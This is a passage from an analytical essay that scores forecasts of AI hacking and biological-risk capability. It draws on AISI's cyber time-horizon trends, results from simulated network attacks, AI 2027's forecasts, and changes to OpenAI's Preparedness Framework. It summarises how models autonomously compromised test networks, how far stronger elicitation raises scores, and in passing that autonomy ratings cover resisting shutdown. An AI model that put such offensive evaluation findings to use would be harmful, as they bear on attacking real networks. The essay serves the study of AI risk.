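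The 4% is also less impressive than it looks because it was the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack.

An older Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), had a much higher bar. It asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave this about a 0.5% chance, and the question resolved No.

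Both crowds did well on paper, but these results can't tell us whether they were biased. Suppose the true chance of the RAND event had been 12%, three times the forecast. The question would still have resolved No 88% of the time. For n independent questions with a true probability q, the chance that every one resolves No is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each question had a 12% chance of resolving Yes (q = 12%), ten questions would all resolve No 28% of the time, and it would take 24 questions to bring that chance below 5%. On the Metaculus question, a crowd that gave 0.5% to an event with a true chance of 5% would look right 19 times out of 20.

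Signed errors are misleading here too. Any probability above zero counts as an overestimate when the event doesn't happen, so resolved questions about rare disasters will show small overestimates until the first disaster occurs, when they will show one very large underestimate.

Forecasts that are still open disagree widely. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. On Metaculus, a question listed beside the one from dschwarz and will_aldred asks about an AI malfunction that kills at least 1,000 people or causes $200 billion of damage before 2032, and forecasters gave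 it a 40% chance. Any event that large would almost certainly meet LEAP's lower threshold, so at least one of the two estimates is far off.

Cybercrime losses should be a better test, because the FBI reports a figure every year and forecasts of it can be too high or too low. The figure includes crimes that don't involve AI, so it is only a partial measure of the hazard. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach nearly $27 billion in 2026. LEAP's experts expect $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly.

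## Did trend lines for cyber capability fall behind like those for software?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures the cyber hazard by the length of hacking task that a model can complete by itself. This measure is quicker and narrower than yearly crime losses. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. In April two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied.

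### From hacking tasks to a doubling time

AISI borrowed its method from METR's time horizon for software, but in AISI's tasks a model must find and exploit a weakness, for instance by attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model with a simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), and it uses the 80% horizon. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

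H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here t is the number of months since the start, H₀ is the starting horizon, and D is the doubling time. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, but this estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's own and to the same budget. The low budget keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do.

### Eight months, then 4.7

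AISI first published the eight-month doubling time in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report shows the length of task that models could complete half the time rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It labels eight months "an estimated upper bound", meaning the true doubling time could be shorter. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gave the figure without that label, and by May 2026 AISI was calling it simply its November estimate.

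The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while the published eight-month trend starts in early 2023 and so averages slow early growth with faster later growth. AISI had also based the December chart entirely on experts' estimates of task length, before it reported any measured human times. Some of the drop from 8 to 4.7 months therefore reflects a change of method and period, and the lower figure is consistent with eight months being an "upper bound".

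Still, the two figures lead to very different plans. The table starts every trend from the same 16-minute horizon and includes two software doubling times for comparison.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 7 months | METR, software since 2019 | 53 minutes | 2 hours 52 minutes |
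| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |
| 4.2 months | METR's data, software since late 2024 | 1 hour 56 minutes | 14 hours |

In the 4.7-month row, for example, the horizon doubles 12/4.7 = 2.55 times in a year, and 2^2.55 is about 5.9, so 16 minutes becomes 94. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, someone using the eight-month figure would have expected a 94-minute horizon after 20 months instead of 12.

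### When models overtake a trend line

AISI says its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", but journalists treated it as a prediction, as in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI gave no date or probability, so the curve itself can't be scored as a forecast. The simplest forecast a reader could have made from it is that the next models would fall on the curve. That forecast can be scored, and it was too low in April 2026.

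It is difficult to say how much too low the trend line was, because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours, but Sonnet 4.5 came out only about six months before Mythos Preview.

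But Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its day, and six tasks are very few. If a model could solve only 61% of all eight-hour hacking tasks, its chance of solving six chosen at random would be

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

So a perfect record on these six tasks doesn't quite establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. AISI also has only a few human timings for them. If experts needed half as long as AISI estimates, a horizon in that range would halve, which equals 4.7 months of progress on the February trend. If AISI overestimated the times only for long tasks, recent growth would also look too fast, since only recent models can solve those tasks.

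Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The index includes AISI's own tasks, so it is only partly independent evidence, but other tests also contributed to the jump, including two on exploiting known flaws in real software.

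The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known weakness. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

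### One jump or faster growth?

In May AISI could not tell whether the April models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The two possibilities have different consequences for forecasters. Suppose someone keeps extending the 4.7-month trend. If April was a single jump worth seven months, the forecasts will stay seven months late. If the doubling time has really fallen to three months, they will be about seven months late after one year and nearly 14 after two:

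months late after t months = t × (4.7/3) − t

A single trend line that fell behind can't distinguish these cases, because both look the same when the error reaches seven months. Scores from later in the year help a little. The security company Irregular developed CyScenarioBench, a test of complete multi-stage attacks, and told Epoch AI that scores from different AI companies are comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds scores for two later OpenAI models.

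| Model | Released | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

The best score rose modestly until July and then sharply in September. These figures are hard to reconcile with a one-off jump followed by a long pause, but they are consistent with a jump followed by growth at the old rate. AISI has since leaned towards the view that progress is accelerating. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes a December post in which AISI says there is no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow down.

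### Other researchers' trend lines

In July 2025, four months before AISI published its eight-month estimate, Peters (2025) published a faster one in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. He applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and models from the previous five years, and found a doubling time of about five months. He called the paper a rough research note. Each model had one attempt at each task, and most of the human times were estimates, as he acknowledges in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

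Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, did a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's doubling time as 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. The best models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts just over three hours. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reproduces a passage from the study that places both models above both trend lines, even before Mythos Preview came out.

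These studies agree on the direction but on little else. Peters' doubling time of five months is about half of Lyptus' 9.8, though both come from several years of models and the same general method. That difference is larger than AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7. The horizons differ even more. In mid-2025 Peters found that the best models succeeded half the time on six-minute tasks, while AISI's figure for the same success rate was over an hour. Choosing other tasks, or testing models more carefully, can evidently change a horizon by a factor of ten. Doubling times are therefore safer to compare within one study than between two.

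In every study that split its data, growth was faster in the recent part. Fitting one exponential to the whole history therefore tends to produce forecasts that are too low, because the older models reduce the slope. Using only recent models removes most of that problem but leaves few data points. AISI recalculated its February estimate with each model dropped in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. So one odd result can't explain why the April models were so far above the trend line.

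### Was cyber a separate surprise?

AISI's revision is almost the same size as the one for software. METR's doubling time for software tasks went from about seven months, measured since 2019, to 4.2 months, which is what AISI calculates from METR's data for models since late 2024. Dividing the old figure by the new one gives

Cyber: 8 / 4.7 = 1.70  
Software: 7 / 4.2 = 1.67

Extending the older trend for a year would have given a horizon 2.1 times too short in cyber and 2.2 times too short in software. In both fields, the faster trend begins with reasoning models. A forecaster who had noticed what those models did for programming could have predicted most of the change in hacking, which depends on many of the same skills. Up to February 2026, then, the errors in the two fields look like a single surprise.

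The comparison for April is less clear. AISI found that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. This understates the jump, because one extra model can't change a fitted slope much. METR's 80% horizon gives a more direct comparison. Mythos Preview raised it from 1.5 hours to about 3.1, a little over one doubling, or four and a half months of progress at the recent rate. If the previous record was on trend, Mythos Preview was at most four and a half months ahead in software, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of seven months in cyber.

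Epoch AI's interval starts at three months, so the same jump of about four months would fit both cyber and software. More likely, most of the error was shared and cyber had a smaller surprise of its own. Anthropic announced a leap in cyber skills specifically, and AISI's July review, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counts the April models among the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. But neither statement compares hacking with software, and a difference of two or three months is within the error of either index.

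### AI 2027's hacking forecasts

Unlike AISI's curve, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the security supplement to *AI 2027*, gives dated forecasts. It predicted how well the best AI system at OpenBrain, a fictional leading US company, would hack at the end of each year. One forecast was for performance on Cybench, the set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. The other was for a "hacking horizon", the length T for which an AI system can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five professionals time T, at no greater cost.

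| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Doubling time over the previous year | – | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last row is a calculation from Dean's figures. Going from 50 minutes to five hours in 12 months takes log₂(300/50), or about 2.6, doublings, which is one every 4.6 months. In April 2025, Dean therefore expected almost exactly the growth rate that AISI measured the following February.

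The Cybench forecasts are for the company's best model, whether or not it is public. The model may submit up to ten answers per task, with feedback on whether each is right, but its computing can't cost more than the wages of people who could do the same work. The best public score for December 2025 was 82%, two points above Dean's forecast. Unreleased models and extra attempts could only have raised that score. The cost limit could have lowered it, but only on tasks where the computing cost more than a security professional's wages. Dean's forecast was probably a little too low, but much closer than the AI 2025 survey's median forecast of 62%, which was made under stricter rules.

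Dean predicted 100% for December 2026. Epoch AI considered that Mythos Preview, a model from April, had essentially saturated Cybench by June. If Dean's forecast rose at a steady rate in log-odds, as it did between his first two dates, it would have been about 88% in April. He again underestimated progress slightly, by some months at most, but scores this close to a test's maximum don't allow a more exact estimate.

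The hacking horizon can't be scored on Dean's terms because nobody has timed five-person teams on a representative set of hacking tasks, and converting other results is unreliable. Dean's curve would put the horizon at about 67 minutes in February 2026. Lyptus' figure of a little over three hours for one expert becomes about 38 minutes if five people can share the work perfectly. Dean also divides contest times by five, because contest organisers choose problems they know are solvable, while a real attacker may try several dead ends. If that correction applies to Lyptus' tasks, the 38 minutes becomes eight. A fivefold increase takes almost 11 months at Dean's growth rate, so his forecast could have been several months too early or more than a year too early, depending on whether the correction applies.

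Dean also expected China's leading company to stay about six months behind the US until early 2027. In July 2026, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as the best models released four to seven months earlier. The forecast looks about right, though Dean meant US companies' internal models, which may be some way ahead of the released ones.

The boldest forecasts are for 2027. In the supplement, the horizon reaches 24 hours in April, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December, doubling about once a month until August and about every two weeks after that. These forecasts rest on the assumption that AI systems will by then have made AI research a thousand times faster. Dean's accuracy in 2025 and 2026 is little evidence for them, because it came from extending a trend in test scores.

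### Attacks on simulated networks

Time horizons come from short, separate tasks. AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished it.

| Network | Model | Completed attacks |
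|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI reported in April that the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within weeks, a later version of the same model had doubled the number of complete attacks. An update to an existing model can therefore make a forecast about "the next model" out of date.

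The first two networks had no defenders, and the models began with a foothold inside. AISI then spent five months with security specialists building Zero Energy, the harder network of a fictional research company. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, its machines had automated protection, and it had no deliberately planted way in. The task was to recover a password code that would give control of the research network.

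Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, solved it in every run that finished, so the forecast was at least four months too late. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI also said that cyber progress in 2026 outpaced its forecasts even though it kept raising them during the year. Nobody can calculate the average error without the forecasts themselves, but errors that stay in one direction after repeated corrections are a sign of bias.

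A configuration error complicates the Zero Energy result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models therefore attacked an easier network than the one AISI's forecast was about. The error can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run on the same range, but it could account for some or all of the four months.

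AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and no security staff watched for intruders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team some time to respond. All twelve attempts succeeded, but they were against the same network, so they don't show how reliable the attacks would be against others.

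Results on real products are more mixed. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

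The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped design Zero Energy, considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that lack basic protections, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The centre also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to correct the router and test models from starting points both outside and inside the network. Starting GPT-6 Astra from the outside would show whether AISI's original forecast was wrong about the network it had in mind.

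## How do threshold definitions change the verdict on a forecast?

AISI's forecast about Zero Energy is hard to judge because the finished network differed from the one AISI had planned. Some forecasts in the AI 2025 survey have a similar problem, because they were about risk levels that OpenAI replaced in April 2025.

Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level of risk in each of four areas by the end of the year. Epoch AI lists their median answers and the organisers' rulings:

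| Risk area | Starting level | Level in the question | Median probability | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void |

Model autonomy includes a system's ability to improve itself or resist being shut down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines the levels, which are, in ascending order, Low, Medium, High and Critical. The survey used the "pre-mitigation" level, which describes a model before OpenAI adds safeguards such as refusals.

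### Where OpenAI's models started

Published accounts disagree about the starting levels. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. Epoch AI lists it as Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report published with the release, confirms Epoch AI's version. The survey's wording also fits that version, because it asked whether a model would reach Medium on cybersecurity, which would have been pointless if o1-preview already had.

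The mix-up matters most for biology. A model starting at Low would have had to climb two levels within a year to reach High, so a 30% forecast would have been quite bold, but from Medium it needed to climb only one level.

The system card also explains that OpenAI's staff run tests as indicators, and that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results and sets the level. In cybersecurity, the final o1-preview solved 7.3% of professional-level hacking challenges given 12 attempts at each, and the committee chose Low. In biology, OpenAI found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which was enough for Medium. OpenAI thought non-experts still couldn't make one, because the work takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace.

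Anyone forecasting a risk level is therefore forecasting a committee's decision. The committee was already allowing for its own uncertainty in 2024, when it gave o1-preview the same risk levels with safeguards as without them, "to err on the side of caution".

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The new framework has only two levels, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the change, which affected the survey's four areas as follows:

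| Area in the survey | After April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked, but with no Medium level |
| CBRN | Biology and chemistry tracked; nuclear and radiological risks a research topic |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy a research topic |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by means such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. After this change, OpenAI had no persuasion risk level to report for the rest of 2025, however persuasive its models became.

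This problem did not affect the cybersecurity and autonomy questions because models had already reached Medium. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated that model Medium for autonomy. The cybersecurity ruling is based on Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. It solved 70% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, compared with 23% for o1. OpenAI may not have tested every model in the same way, but with a difference that large, the higher level probably reflected a real gain in ability.

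Had progress been a few months slower, both questions would probably have been void as well, since neither had a Medium level to resolve to after April. This creates a bias in which forecasts get a score. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 events like the cybersecurity one, and 60% is exactly right. If the chance of the event is the same every month, the share that happens in the three and a half months before a revision is

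1 − 0.4^(3.5/12) ≈ 23%

About 23 questions resolve Yes, and the revision voids the other 77. None can resolve No, because that would have required waiting until December. The forecaster's 60% was the correct probability, but it looks too low because every question that still counts resolved Yes.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how early the events came. A forecast of 60% by December implies a 50% chance by about the end of September, and a forecast of 65% implies a 50% chance by the end of August. OpenAI announced both levels by mid-April, at least four months before those dates. But even with accurate forecasts, each event would come that early about a quarter of the time, and only early events could be scored, so this is weak evidence that respondents underestimated the pace of progress.

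### Did any model reach High in biology?

Under the old framework, as Epoch AI quotes it, a model could reach High on CBRN in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or it could provide "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. Many respondents doubted that models would do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the second is disputed.

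Early in 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Deep Research system card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. But its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, placed both models below High in every area.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having crossed the High threshold in biology and chemistry. OpenAI described the decision as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

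The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a pre-mitigation score of High or above on CBRN, and the answer could be read as Yes or No. The case for Yes is that OpenAI publicly placed a model in a category called High. OpenAI had dropped nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked areas, but that makes little difference because a biological threat alone would have met the old condition. The case for No is that OpenAI treated the model as High, which is different from finding that it was High, and was by then using another framework.

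In May 2025 the organisers, Binksmith and colleagues, expected to rule the question ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked biological risk, but it counts as Yes in the published results. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of these rulings, so he kept his own forecasts off the named leaderboard.

Epoch AI also defends the ruling on capability grounds, saying that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from the end of 2025, seems to have met the bar for helping non-experts. It cites a study in which, it says, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. The study appears to be the survey about the virology test, which doesn't measure uplift. The novice trial did measure uplift, but with models older than GPT-5.2, so neither source shows whether GPT-5.2 met the bar.

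The condition is also hard to apply because one sentence contains two different standards. "Meaningfully improved assistance" is relative, and a model could provide it by raising a novice's chance of success from 7% to 10%. "Enables anyone with basic training" is close to an absolute standard, and a novice who still fails nine times in ten falls far short of it. Two careful people could therefore look at the same trial and disagree about whether a model is High.

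A forecast that OpenAI would rate o3 High would have been too early, even though o3 matched the virologists years sooner than experts expected.

### What Metaculus did

Metaculus carried the same four questions, each with six to nine forecasters, and resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy questions Yes. The CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), stood at 40% in July 2025, with a range from 25% to 65%, and was due to be resolved on 1 January 2026. In July 2026 Metaculus still showed no resolution, and the forecast had fallen to 10%. The persuasion question had also fallen, from 40% to 15%, without being resolved.

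A forecaster who thought ChatGPT agent had resolved the CBRN question Yes would have forecast close to 100%. The fall to 10% suggests that the few people still updating their forecasts didn't think a precautionary designation would count, though with so few forecasters, one person could have moved the figure a lot. A 10% forecast will score 0.81 if Metaculus eventually resolves the question Yes and 0.01 if it resolves No.

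### Scoring the survey both ways

On the published rulings, the Brier scores for the survey's median answers are

Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16  
CBRN: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49  
Autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

These average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. CBRN accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. The average changes considerably if the organisers rule differently on that one question:

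| Ruling on CBRN | Score for CBRN | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.49 | 0.26 over three questions |
| No, because a precaution doesn't count | 0.09 | 0.12 over three questions |
| Void, as the organisers expected in May | None | 0.14 over two questions |

If the CBRN question resolves No, respondents did about twice as well as someone who always answers 50%, and the CBRN forecast goes from the worst of the three to the best.

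It is easy to read too much into 0.26. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, doesn't score zero. For a forecast of p, that person's expected score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

Perfectly calibrated forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% would be expected to score 0.23 on average. The respondents' 0.26 is barely worse than that, and their 0.12 is better.

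It is also not very surprising that all three questions resolved Yes. The respondents' own probabilities gave this a 12% chance if the outcomes were independent (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). But a strong new model could raise several levels at once, and if the outcomes were as closely correlated as possible, the chance would be 30%. The three Yes resolutions are therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

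If OpenAI had kept its persuasion category, the 40% forecast on the void question would have scored 0.36 for a Yes and 0.16 for a No. The average over all four questions would have been between 0.13 and 0.28, depending on the rulings on persuasion and CBRN. With so few questions, the rulings affect the average more than most differences in forecasting skill do.

### Was the biology forecast wrong about the models or about OpenAI?

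Epoch AI thinks the CBRN forecast was low more likely because respondents underestimated how much models could help with biology than because they expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a high level. That expectation would apply to all four areas, not just CBRN.

They may instead have underestimated OpenAI's caution. Let d be the chance that evidence shows a model has crossed the threshold, and c the chance that OpenAI presumes a crossing if the evidence doesn't show one. Then

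P(OpenAI reports High) = d + (1 − d) × c

A respondent who thinks d is 15% and c is 18% would get about 30% from the formula, which is the survey's median answer. If they instead think c is 70%, they would get about 75%, and their score if the question resolves Yes would fall from 0.49 to 0.06, even though their opinion of the models is the same. Published results give only the total, so readers can't tell how much of the error came from d and how much from c.

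Caution probably matters less for the cybersecurity and autonomy questions. The old rules allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium or below, so the committee had less reason to worry about a Medium rating. High was the lowest level at which a model needed safeguards strong enough to bring its rating back down to Medium or below before release.

### Later designations

Companies have continued to classify models as a precaution since 2025, but they don't all mean the same thing by "precaution". In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a presumption. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. A forecast that OpenAI would say it couldn't rule out the Critical level would have come true less than a month before a forecast that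 it would place a model there.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In a small trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as a control group did without it. This was below the fivefold gain that Anthropic had treated as the level of serious concern. But the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. Unless the scale ran above 100%, the trial could not have shown a fivefold gain, however dangerous the model was.

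Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A forecast that Anthropic's models would provide serious help with chemical or biological weapons could therefore be right in a year when a forecast that they would cross CB-2 was wrong.

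Google sets an early-warning level below its actual threshold to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for CBRN in 2025. Reaching that level doesn't show that the model crossed the actual threshold, and Google did not presume that it had. A forecasting question about whether a model will "reach Google's CBRN threshold" needs to specify which level counts.

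### When precaution makes forecasts look slow

Precaution moves a designation earlier, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose a developer's best estimate of a model's ability rises by r points a month and could be wrong by m points in either direction. A cautious developer presumes a crossing once the estimate is within m points of the threshold. It can demonstrate a crossing only once the estimate is m points above. The time between the two is

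gap = 2m / r

If the estimate could be wrong by 10 points in either direction and rises by 5 points a month, the top of its error range reaches the threshold four months before the bottom does. Someone who correctly forecast the date of demonstration would look four months too slow if the organisers counted the precautionary designation. With less reliable tests, the margin of error might be 20 points, and the same forecast would look eight months too slow even though the models had improved no faster. A jump in designations can therefore mean that developers have become less sure about their models.

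This is a good reason to discount the CBRN result as evidence that forecasters underestimate dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't make the forecast a success. People who plan safeguards need to know when a company can no longer rule out a danger, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for someone to cause harm. They may find it more useful to forecast the date of the precautionary designation, and 30% was too low if they relied on it.

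### When moving a threshold makes forecasts look fast

A company can also make a forecast look too fast by raising a threshold or interpreting it more strictly. A model that would have met the old threshold then falls short, and the forecast resolves No. A stricter interpretation doesn't require any change to the written definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework has almost nothing on the tests themselves. If OpenAI replaced an easy hacking test with a harder one, High would be harder to reach even though its definition stayed the same. The critique singles out the cybersecurity thresholds as especially worrying.

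There is no sign that this happened to the survey's three scored questions, all of which resolved Yes. But OpenAI's revision did prevent one question from being resolved and left another to the organisers' discretion. Removing a level tends to hide forecasts that were too fast, because the events they predicted are the ones that haven't happened when the revision comes. The revision therefore probably made the respondents' forecasts look slower than they were.

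Better wording could prevent much of this. Question writers could specify the text of a framework on a given date and name the people who will apply that text if the company changes the framework. OpenAI had described its framework as a "living document" since 2023, so a revision was foreseeable. Question writers could also ask for two probabilities, one that the company will treat a model as High and another that it will report evidence that the model crossed the threshold. The organisers left the risk levels out of their 2026 survey.

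## How much of the error comes from how hard models were pushed in testing?

Even when definitions stay the same, a model's score depends partly on how it is tested. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and it solved about 33% of the problems. The same model had solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

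A gap that large can make a sound forecast look bad. Suppose a forecaster knows only the 33% and expects models to gain 1.0 in log-odds over the next year, which gives 57%. Models gain exactly 1.0, but next year's tester uses the better scaffold, and the best score is 82%. The forecaster was right about the models and still missed by 25 points. In log-odds,

forecast − result = (g′ − g) − e

where g′ is the improvement the forecaster expected in the models, g is the actual improvement, and e is what better testing added between the starting score and the result. In the example g′ − g is zero and e is 1.2, so the whole error comes from testing. If the starting score came from the better scaffold and the result from the simple one, e would be −1.2. The forecaster would predict 82%, see 57% and appear to have overestimated.

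### Weak and strong forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for January 2026 for models using their simple scaffold, which stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, and for models using the best publicly known scaffolds.

| Test | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
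| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The SWE-bench forecast was 27 points too low or six points too high, depending on the scaffold. Both forecasts for Cybench, a test built from hacking contests, were too low, by 27 and 16 points. The higher forecast is fairer to score, because Manifold's version of the survey's Cybench question allowed tools, scaffolds and other elicitation, as long as the system had no systematic unfair advantage over the human contestants.

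Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and 22 months later, in January 2028, with the simple scaffold. On Cybench, where testers had made less effort, the gap between the two forecasts was only six months.

Other hacking tests show that much larger gains were possible. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, list cases in which a later team got far more out of AI systems than the original testers had:

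| Test | First report | After more elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% |
| InterCode-CTF, with GPT-4o | 40% | 92% |

The InterCode-CTF improvement took five weeks. Petrov and Volkov picked these cases to show that testers had underestimated AI systems, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

### What outsiders found in two contests

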